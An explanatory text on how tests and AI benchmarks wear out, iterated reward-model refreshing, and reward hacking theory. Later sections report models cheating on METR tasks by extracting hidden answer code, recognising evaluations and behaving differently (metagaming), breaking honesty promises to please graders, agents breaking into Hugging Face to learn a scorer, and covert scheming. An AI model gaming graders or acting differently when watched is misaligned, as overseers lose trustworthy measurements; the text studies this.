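A separate comparison test is often unavailable, and when there is one, pupils may not try hard on it. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, propose building the check into the official test. They describe a test as a set of skills, each with two weights. The *test weight* is how much the score rises for a small improvement in the skill (the partial derivative of the score with respect to the skill). The *inference weight* is how much the skill matters to the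 conclusion people draw from the score. When the two sets of weights differ, teaching to the test weights inflates scores.

This happens in two ways. *Reallocation* means moving lessons from topics the test leaves out to topics it covers. Pupils may really improve on the tested topics, but their scores no longer represent the whole subject. *Coaching* means teaching details that matter only for the test. For instance, most questions about Pythagoras' theorem have whole-number answers, because pupils can't calculate square roots by hand. One test-preparation book therefore told pupils to memorize the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, which let them answer such questions without understanding the theorem.

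Koretz and Béguin suggest two kinds of *audit item*, one for each problem. A content audit item covers a topic that matters but normally doesn't appear. A style audit item covers a normal topic in an unfamiliar form, such as a Pythagoras question that needs a calculator and has no whole-number answer. The same pupils answer both kinds in the same sitting, so they have little reason to try harder on one than the other.

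Koretz and colleagues tried this on New York's maths tests in three grades. In one trial, they placed up to four audit items in each form of the live test, in slots the state normally used to try out new questions. In another, they used questions the state had added on topics it had never tested.

Pupils might do worse on audit items because the items are harder, so a gap between scores on the two kinds of item doesn't prove inflation. The researchers instead asked whether the gap was wider for the pupils teachers had the strongest reason to coach, mainly those who had just missed the passing score the year before. In many trials it was, and the gap was also related to poverty in the school. Several trials found nothing, but each pupil answered so few audit items that inflation could easily have gone undetected.

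Audit items also wear out. If the calculator question appears every year, teachers will prepare students for it too, so the state has to keep inventing forms of question that nobody expects.

### Benchmarks that change with the models

AI developers wear out tests faster than schools do. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, was meant to be too hard for the methods of the time, but models reached its ceiling within a year, according to *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). The same kinds of model still failed simple questions written to expose their shortcuts, so GLUE had become too easy and had also, at least in part, stopped measuring language ability.

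A *dynamic benchmark* is a test whose items change as the systems it measures improve. Dynabench, a website that Facebook's AI researchers built with several universities, collects new items as follows:

1. Researchers choose one or more strong models as the target.
2. A person writes a question that she expects the model to get wrong and another person to get right. She sees the model's answer immediately and can try again.
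3. Other people check the questions that fooled the model.
4. Researchers use the valid questions to test models and to train stronger ones, which become the targets of the next round.

The best-known product of this method is Adversarial NLI, a test of *natural language inference*, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first of its three rounds targeted a single model, BERT. The second and third targeted groups of stronger models that had also trained on the questions from earlier rounds. Models that scored over 90% on older tests of the same skill scored no higher than 50% on these two rounds, where random guessing would score about 33%.

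The writers soon found it harder to fool the models. In the later rounds, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a valid question that the model got wrong. In a similar project on reading comprehension, as the models improved, people took longer to write each valid question and answered more of those questions wrong themselves. Kiela and colleagues expected to need trained linguists.

The questions also depend on the target model. A writer trying to fool one model learns its weaknesses, which other models may not share, so the test can understate the target's ability compared with theirs. Dynabench's fourth round used two models with different architectures as targets, which reduces this problem for the same reason that varied members help an ensemble.

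Another approach is to base questions on new material instead of asking people to fool a model. LiveBench, which White, Dooley and colleagues introduced in 2024, draws its questions from recent maths competitions, research papers and news articles, and scores the answers automatically against known solutions. A model is unlikely to have seen such recent material in training. Each set of questions loses this advantage once newer models have trained on it, so LiveBench keeps adding more.

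New questions of a familiar type have the same limit as a parallel form of a test. They reveal whether a model has memorized old answers, but not whether its developers have trained it heavily on that type of question. The pupils in the 1991 study did as well on the parallel form of Test B as on Test B itself.

### Why chasing mistakes can stall

Researchers also train models on the questions in dynamic benchmarks, hoping that each round will remove more weaknesses. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, ask whether this keeps working. In their model, developers can train a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on whatever questions the benchmark contains. People then find every question the classifier gets wrong, and the organizers add these to the benchmark. Each added set has the same weight as the original questions. At the end, all the classifiers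 decide by majority vote.

If ε were zero, no two classifiers would be wrong about the same question, so the majority of any three would always be right.

With a small positive ε, three rounds still help a great deal. Suppose ε is 1% and the original questions are representative:

- Classifier A is wrong on at most 1% of all questions.
- A's mistakes make up half of the next benchmark, so B is wrong on at most 2% of them. A and B therefore share mistakes on at most 0.02% of all questions.
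- B is also wrong on at most 2% of all questions, because the original questions make up the other half.
- The third benchmark has three equal parts, so C is wrong on at most 3% of each. C shares mistakes with A on at most 0.03% of all questions and with B on at most 0.06%.

The majority is wrong only when at least two classifiers are wrong, which happens on at most 0.11% of questions. In general, the error falls from order ε to order ε².

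More rounds may not reduce the error much further. Shirali and colleagues prove that there are cases in which the error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds follow and however the organizers weight the questions and votes. This is because a new classifier can get questions wrong that earlier classifiers had learned to answer. For example, after 19 sets of mistakes have been added, the benchmark has 20 equal parts, so if ε is 5%, a new classifier can meet the required standard while getting one whole part wrong. The limit of 11ε² in the example above is much higher than ε²/8, so extra rounds could still help somewhat.

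Simulations of the process used CIFAR-10 photographs and a natural language inference dataset, with no human participants. They included only examples that a base model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The average error never reached zero, and for the photographs, runs that started badly mostly stayed bad. The models were small, so these results don't show when a modern model would stop improving.

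Wrong labels make things worse. Suppose 5% of the items in a yes-or-no task have random labels. Any classifier will be marked wrong on about half of these, or 2.5% of all items. If it also makes real mistakes on 1%, about 70% of the items it appears to get wrong are only badly labelled. The organizers then add these items to the next round. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the share of random labels is larger than ε, such items can make up a substantial part of the benchmark for many rounds. Dynabench's checkers should remove most obvious labelling mistakes, but they can't give a correct label to a question on which reasonable people disagree.

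A more elaborate design reduces the error further, to the order of ε³. The organizers run the three-round process three times, starting each run from the original questions plus the mistakes of the earlier runs' combined classifiers, and then let the three combined classifiers vote. Shirali and colleagues had hoped for ε⁴, but prove that ε³ is the best guarantee for this design. The design needs nine rounds of question writing instead of three, and the organizers can't do the runs in parallel, because the writers might find the same weaknesses in each. Another layer would need 27 rounds, and Shirali and colleagues knew of no published study that had gone beyond 20.

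### How long recent AI benchmarks lasted

In practice, organizations often replace the whole benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, tests whether models can fix 500 real bugs in open-source software by running each project's tests on their fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, and a later page by the research organisation Epoch AI say that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 often-failed problems OpenAI checked had tests that rejected correct solutions.

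That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that fixed every bug in a reasonable way could therefore have scored well below 100%, and some of the highest scores may reflect memorized solutions or lucky matches with what the tests expected. The benchmark wore out before models had saturated it. After an audit in 2026, OpenAI also stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro, a harder alternative that Scale AI had released only in September 2025.

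FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. It appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, of which the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The score is easier to trust because Epoch had already corrected the errors, though equally hard problems from other mathematicians would be a stronger check.

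The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes puzzles that people find easy and machines find hard, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored under 1% when the test was released, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A test can't distinguish between models if they all fail it, just as it can't if they all pass. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%.

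In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and a test. It scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare the model with others, which leaves room to measure further progress on a benchmark that the 99.9% score would make already saturated.

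| Benchmark | Released | End of its useful life | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 2018 | Models reached the ceiling | Under a year |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Audit, February 2026 | At most 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Successor, March 2026 | About a year |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Saturated, September 2026 | 14 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | Audit, 2026 | At most about a year |
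| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Still in use with the standard harness | At least five months |

These durations are rough, and most are probably too long. Models had learned some of the SWE-bench Verified problems before anybody published an audit, and a successor's release shows only when its makers wanted a new test. Even these estimates are much shorter than the decade or so for which researchers compared models on ImageNet. An English exam takes about three years to settle after a reform, and every benchmark in the table except ARC-AGI-3 had lost most of its use by that age.

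### What renewal costs

The most obvious burden of replacing a test is writing new items. If fewer than one attempt in ten fools the model, a test of 1,000 adversarial questions takes more than 10,000 attempts, and other people then have to check the successful ones. Hard tests need scarcer writers, such as research mathematicians, and the sooner a test wears out, the less use people get from their work.

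Hard or hastily written questions are also more likely to contain mistakes. Epoch's 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Errors are easy to miss while models score 5%, because everyone expects the models to fail. They matter much more when scores are near the top of the scale, where a model's remaining failures may all be on faulty questions. Checking only the questions that strong models get wrong will find many of these errors, but it will miss questions where the models give the same wrong answer as the answer key.

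The longest-lasting harm from replacing a test is that new scores can't be compared with old ones. reardon and colleagues found that a state's test and pass marks had stayed the same between a pair of NAEP years in only 64% of cases. Between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new tests, the figure was 17%. In the other states, nobody can use the state test results to tell whether pupils improved. FrontierMath has the same problem on a small scale, because its scores of 5% in 2025 and 97.6% in 2026 come from different sets of problems.

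Giving the old and new tests to the same people or models at the same time would link the two scales. This is easier with AI, because a developer who has kept last year's model can run it on this year's benchmark, but the third-graders tested in 1986 were no longer third-graders when the researchers returned. Schools more often link tests by repeating some questions or by keeping new ones very similar to old ones. Koretz and Béguin point out that this makes the link more precise but also gives coaches the predictable patterns they need, so a school system has to give up some comparability each year to keep its test from wearing out.

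## Updating a reward model while it is being optimized

A school test lasts for years before it needs replacing, but a reward model can wear out within a single training run. A developer can renew it during the run by repeating a loop:

1. Optimize the policy against the current reward model for a limited distance.
2. Sample new answers from the optimized policy.
3. Ask people, or another model, to compare these answers.
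4. Train a new reward model on the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new reward model.

Researchers call this *iterated preference learning*. It turns answers that were out of distribution for the old reward model into training examples for the new one. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length from answers of up to 300 words may lead the policy to write 900-word answers. Once judges have compared some of these with shorter answers and preferred the shorter ones, the next reward model can be trained on those comparisons and no longer has to extrapolate from answers of up to 300 words.

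Bai and colleagues used the loop in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They thought their reward models were unreliable at high scores because the comparisons contained few very good answers. They therefore had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policies, mixed these comparisons with the older data, and trained new reward models and policies.

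The first refreshed policies did better, but they also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues then trained two policies of 52 billion parameters with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 of the original comparisons. The other used about 15,000 of these, plus 15,000 comparisons of answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several and 15,000 comparisons of answers from refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain came from which answers people had compared.

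Better answers are also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted the human choice 74% of the time for the original answers, 70% for the picked answers and 67% for answers from refreshed policies.

### Fixed and refreshed reward models compared

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models, and scored the policies with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score of the policy trained against the first reward model collapsed to a negative value, while the scores of policies trained in the fourth round stayed positive. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

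More data explains part of this, because the best version trained each reward model on all the comparisons so far. But the policy also avoided the collapse when Wolf and colleagues trained the fourth reward model on only the latest round, which was no larger than the first, so fresh answers helped even without extra data.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated the reward model after every policy update instead of in a few large rounds. The reward model scored the policy's solutions to mathematics problems, given a reference answer for each. At each step, the algorithm took a solution that a rule-based checker accepted, had a language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer, and trained the reward model to score the original higher than the rewrite. When the reward model was fixed, accuracy collapsed at about step 120, just as the reward jumped to nearly 1, its maximum. When the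 reward model was updated, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

The policy trained on the rule-based checker's verdicts alone reached an average accuracy of 57.5%, compared with 58.0% for the updated reward model. The experiment is good evidence that updating prevents a collapse, but a developer with such a checker hardly needs a reward model. The wrong solutions were also artificial, so the reward model never trained on the policy's actual exploits.

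Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, updated a reward without any new judgements. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish expert answers, written by a stronger model, from the policy's own, using eight features such as length and a helpfulness score. Answers that the classifier scored as more expert-like received higher rewards. The classifier had learned to score longer answers as more expert-like, so when the researchers froze it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words). By the end, the frozen classifier rated a random expert answer above a random policy answer only about 8% of the time. When the researchers instead kept refitting the classifier to the policy's latest answers, length stayed near 648 tokens.

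The table compares the fixed and updated rewards in both sets of experiments. The first two rows give average accuracy on five mathematics tests. The last two rows give the policy's win rate against the original model, excluding ties, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Experiment | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reward | Updated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, Qwen policy | 54.9% | 38.9% | 58.0% |
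| Hong and colleagues, Llama policy | 38.5% | 24.8% | 42.7% |
| Wiliński and colleagues, with length as a feature | 79.0% | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Wiliński and colleagues, without length | 79.0% | 83.7% | 84.6% |

In the last row, removing the one feature that the policy exploited helped almost as much as continual updating. This only works if the developer can find the feature, which was easy with eight features and a simple classifier, but a large reward model has no such list of features to inspect. Refitting to expert answers is also limited, because the reward fades as the policy's answers come to resemble the experts'.

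### Searching for exploits before the policy finds them

A developer can also look for a reward model's weaknesses in advance. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this as follows:

1. They take the reward model they want to improve and a second one for comparison.
2. They use reinforcement learning to train an attacking policy, which earns the most for answers that the first model scores above the usual level and the second scores very low.
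3. They keep the answers on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers.
4. They pair each of these with a good ordinary answer, label the ordinary one as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data.
5. They train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again.

After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the improved reward models kept getting better for two to three times as many steps as usual. In tests with a gold reward model, their best score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that they collapsed later. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the attacking policy's answers were too similar.

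The search also found weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges rated the adversarial answer worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs.

Bukharin and colleagues also measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the gold score. It was −0.05 among ordinary answers but −0.70 among the attacking policy's answers. This suggests that disagreement is more useful for finding exploits than for penalizing every answer, as cautious scoring does. But the search can't find an exploit that both reward models score highly.

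*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a similar search but leaves the reward model unchanged. A detector learns to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal features. Training then withholds reward from answers the detector flags, which also rewards the policy for getting past the detector.

### Rewriting rubrics during training

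When a judge grades from a written rubric, developers can update the reward by rewriting the criteria. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that most developers write the rubric before training and keep it fixed, so it can't adapt as the policy's answers change.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) rewrote the rubrics at every step while training an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions online and write long answers with citations. GPT-4.1 read several of the policy's answers to the same question, along with the searches behind them, and wrote new criteria that rewarded strengths the rubric had missed or penalized exploits, such as copying whole passages from a source to make the citations look accurate. A smaller model then scored the answers.

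After each step, the algorithm deleted any new criterion on which all the answers scored the same and kept those that separated the answers most. It never deleted the criteria written before training. Reinforcement learning with these rubrics raised scores by 6.4 to 16.0 points on four tests. The baseline was the same model before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from changing the rubrics.

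More recent methods change less of the rubric at once. *RARE* (2026) replaces only the criteria that the policy has saturated, and keeps the number of criteria and the points for each fixed. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives more weight to criteria that the policy often fails, and clarifies ambiguous wording without changing its core meaning. These limits matter because criteria can drift when the rubric and the policy keep adapting to each other, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns.

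Updating a reward model makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, just as replacing a school test does, so the developer needs a fixed measure outside the training loop to see whether the policy is improving.

Rewriting rubrics takes fewer resources than collecting human judgements, but it adds calls to the judge. *EvoRubrics* (2026) reports 32 judge calls per training step for a fixed rubric, 40 for one that a model rewrites during training, and about 80 for its own method, which trains the rubric writer along with the policy.

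### A budget for refreshing

Suppose a reward model stays reliable for 4 nats of KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved, and each refresh takes 5,000 new judgements. The first reward model covers the first 4 nats, so reaching 20 nats takes four refreshes, or 20,000 new judgements. At five minutes each, that is about ten months of full-time work for one person.

Later refreshes may not last as long, because better answers are harder to judge. The table's final column assumes that each reward model lasts half as long as the one before.

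| Refreshes | New judgements | Reach if each model lasts 4 nats | Reach if each lasts half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 16 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 20 | 7.75 |

If each model lasts half as long as the one before, an extra nat takes 2,500 judgements at the first refresh and 20,000 at the fourth, and the total never reaches 8 nats, however many refreshes there are. In general, if each model lasts a fraction f as long as the one before, the limit is 4/(1 − f) nats. At f = 0.9, reaching 20 nats takes six refreshes and 30,000 judgements. At f = 0.8, the limit is exactly 20 nats, so the total never reaches 20.

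She could instead collect more judgements at each refresh, so that every model lasts 4 nats. If the logarithmic law of Aouad and colleagues applies to each refresh, every extra nat multiplies the judgements needed by about 2.7. The second model then needs about 37,000 judgements instead of 5,000, and the fifth about 213,000. The total is about 515,000, or 26 times the original budget, though the law probably overstates the requirement.

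A more optimistic estimate comes from the reinforcement-learning curve, R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the developer divides the distance d into k equal stages, each with a new reward model that has the same a and b, and that the distances of the stages add up. Each stage gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), so the total is

d(a − b log d + b log k).

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. The term a doesn't change, because new comparisons are as noisy as the old ones. On these assumptions, five stages of 4 nats, or d = 2 each, would reach d = 10, which is 100 nats rather than 5 × 4 = 20. But the plateau after three rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggests that a and b soon change.

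Some methods try to use fewer new judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model in stages on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. Reweighting can't help with answers missing from the old data, like the 900-word ones above. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) continually adapts the reward model to the policy's latest answers, and reports faster training than with a fixed one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) recalibrates its scoring model on one part of the data before every policy update, then uses it to score the rest.

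### How the loop fails

Old exploits can return if the developer drops old data. Suppose the first refresh trains the reward model to penalize very long answers, and the policy stops writing them. The next round's comparisons contain only short answers, so a reward model trained on these alone may overrate very long ones again. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, training on all the data gave higher gold scores than training on the latest round or on a sample of constant size, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Keeping all the data makes each refresh slower than the last, because the fifth reward model trains on five times as many comparisons as the first.

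A rubric can lose a useful criterion in the same way. Once no answer copies its sources, a criterion against copying no longer distinguishes between answers, and the rule in *DR Tulu* deletes it. The policy could then start copying again until the rubric writer adds the criterion back.

A refresh also doesn't help if the judge is vulnerable to the same exploit as the reward model. In the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, which was built on Llama, human judges rated the attacking answer worse in 83% of pairs. A much larger Llama model rated it worse in only 24%, and DeepSeek-R1, from another company, did so in 71%. The Llama judge may have shared the weakness because the two models are related. A developer who retrained the reward model on the Llama judge's verdicts would have paid for new data and left most of the weakness in place.

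Most of the experiments above could not have revealed this problem. Wolf and colleagues, like Coste and colleagues, used the gold reward model as both labeller and judge. Hong and colleagues had a checker, and about 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. Developers have neither a gold reward model nor such a checker for open-ended questions.

The policy also determines which answers the judges see. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, compares this with the feedback loops that arise when analysts reuse the same data. Suppose 99% of the policy's answers already contain an exploit, and the developer draws random pairs of answers for comparison. Only about 2% of the pairs then contain one answer with the exploit and one without, so about 100 of 5,000 judgements provide evidence about it. If she had refreshed the reward model when half the answers contained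 the exploit, about 2,500 would have. A second reward model trained on separate data can help her notice the exploit in time.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse by narrowing the range of answers a policy gives. Bai and colleagues partly countered the narrowing by collecting comparisons from several versions of the policy at once, including some from earlier rounds. Bukharin and colleagues pair each exploit with an ordinary answer, so every new judgement is about the exploit.

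A damaged policy may also be hard to repair, even with a better reward model. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most reliable choice. However, this repeats all the optimization in every round, and the newest reward model has to be reliable throughout, including where earlier ones failed.

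## Whether better measurement can keep up with stronger optimizers

Refreshing a reward model gets harder as the policy improves, because better answers are harder to judge. Pessimists think something similar is true of every remedy that changes the measurement. Their argument has four premises:

1. Any finite set of proxies has some error in common.
2. A stronger optimizer is more likely to find that error.
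3. A capable optimizer can work out what the designer is hiding.
4. Replacing a measure takes time, and the optimizer keeps improving meanwhile.

If all four claims hold without limit, the proxies eventually fail faster than anyone can repair them. Each claim is true to some extent, so the disagreement is mostly about how large the effects are and how fast they happen.

### Whether every set of proxies has a gap

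In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy is *unhackable*, meaning that no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, a plan that earns more points never leaves fewer rooms clean. If it earns a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

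Even the two-room proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic every day, and another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic with 90% probability. On average, the first earns 1 proxy point a day and the second 0.9, but the owner gets 1 clean room a day from the first and 1.9 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the optimizer can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or gives them all the same reward. The result still holds when the choice is limited to policies with high proxy scores or to nearly deterministic ones. It also applies to ensembles, because the average or minimum of several rewards for an action is itself a reward. If the optimizer must choose from a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the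 designer may need to know the true objective to find it.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and they describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true objective rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never produce those policies. A robot that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do this.

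*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the definition too restrictive, and counts optimization as reward hacking only if the true reward falls below that of a *reference policy*, such as the policy before training. Suppose a robot used to clean only the attic, every second day, and now cleans it daily. By this standard it has not hacked its reward, although it still ignores the other rooms. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that optimizing a proxy repaired with feedback never leaves the policy worse than the reference policy. This guarantee is useful, but a policy that meets it can still neglect something important.

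Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks. An AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's true objective, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent always does worse than it could, because it puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities.

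A proof that some neglect is inevitable doesn't show that the neglect is serious, because the size of the loss varies a lot. Suppose there are two equally important qualities, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it, so the ideal split is 50–50. The evaluation covers only one of them. With λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality, but the total value is only 5% below the ideal. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99% of its effort there, and the total value is 23% below the ideal.

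Wang and Huang expect coverage to get worse as agents gain tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Suppose each tool adds one quality to check, and one in ten pairs of tools adds another. An evaluator who builds one check per tool then covers 69% of the qualities with 10 tools, 17% with 100 and 2% with 1,000.

This calculation assumes that each check covers one quality, but a single measure can cover many. A test of whether a finished program works also covers every interaction between tools that affects the result. In principle, one score equal to the true objective would cause no neglect. The number of measures therefore matters less than whether the designer values something that no measure captures, as in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, where the rubrics left out much of what makes an answer good.

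### Whether stronger optimizers find the gap

A shared error does no harm if the optimizer never reaches it. Suppose one in a billion of the starting policy's answers fools every proxy. Best-of-n sampling with 60,000 samples, the most that Gao and colleagues drew, would find such an answer for about 0.006% of prompts. Reinforcement learning could reach it in small steps, but only if the answers along the way also scored well. Making shared errors rare and isolated therefore protects against an optimizer that finds them by trial and error.

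This protection is much weaker against a model that can reason about how its work is scored. If the model finds the flaw and deliberately writes an answer that exploits it, it hardly matters how rarely the starting policy would have produced that answer by chance.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much such exploits can distort a measurement. METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

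| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. It couldn't correct for even the cheating it detected, because it doesn't know whether the model would have solved those tasks without cheating. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

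Stronger models don't always cheat more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found only a weak positive relationship between how much a model reasons and how often it uses an exploit, and the effect varied substantially between models. As with the coding agents in *SpecBench*, a stronger model may need exploits less even if it finds them more easily. The risk is therefore probably concentrated in tasks just beyond a model's ability, which evaluators use to find out how capable it is.

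### Models that reason about their evaluation

In tabletop games, *metagaming* means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers used the word for a model's reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task it was given. They studied o3, one of the company's reasoning models, during part of its capabilities training, before any safety training.

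During this training, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as tests in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. The model also reasoned more about graders and oversight in general, on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this, because in one test the model reasoned about oversight increasingly often while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

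A model can reason about its grader without acting on the result. Behaviour alone rarely settles this, since a model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward looks the same as a well-aligned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the two cases as follows:

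1. They make two copies of a model.
2. They fine-tune one copy on invented documents that say the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy gets documents that say the reverse.
3. They give both copies the same task, in which the model can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.
4. They compare how often each copy breaks the promise. A large difference means the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

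Fine-tuning changes the belief more reliably than a statement in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim or recognize it as part of a test.

Late in o3's capabilities training, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. These versions lacked the safety training that the released o3 received. Højmark and colleagues found that training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points on tests the training had not covered.

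These results weaken the case for adding more graders during training. A model that correctly predicts each new grader gets a high reward from all of them, so training doesn't push it to change how it chooses its answers. Hiding a grader doesn't necessarily help, since the model only needs a good guess about what that grader rewards. Agents can also try to find out how they are scored, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how the test's scorer worked.

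The same problem makes it harder to tell whether safety training works. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that teaching o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written rule against scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers don't share) cut covert actions across a range of tests, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which describes the same work, warns that models' growing ability to recognize tests complicates the results.

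If the training had only taught o3 to recognize tests, and o3 never acted covertly when it recognized one, it would have had to recognize about 97% of the tests to bring its rate of covert action from 13% down to 0.4%. Models mention tests in their written reasoning much less often than that, so the training probably changed more than recognition. But written reasoning gives only a lower bound on recognition, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

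In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert behaviour and adding such awareness reduced it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the field may be entering a "cat-and-mouse game" in which models learn to recognize tests faster than researchers improve them.

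Models still seem to game hidden measures imprecisely. OpenAI found that o3's guesses about its graders were often vague or mistaken. For instance, o3 could recognize an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that the test rewarded obeying every instruction. Metagaming also seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies, counting only what the models wrote down.

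Evaluators may struggle to interpret a fall in visible metagaming. In one test that pressured o3 to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of capabilities training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or to leave its thoughts about the grader out of its reasoning. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

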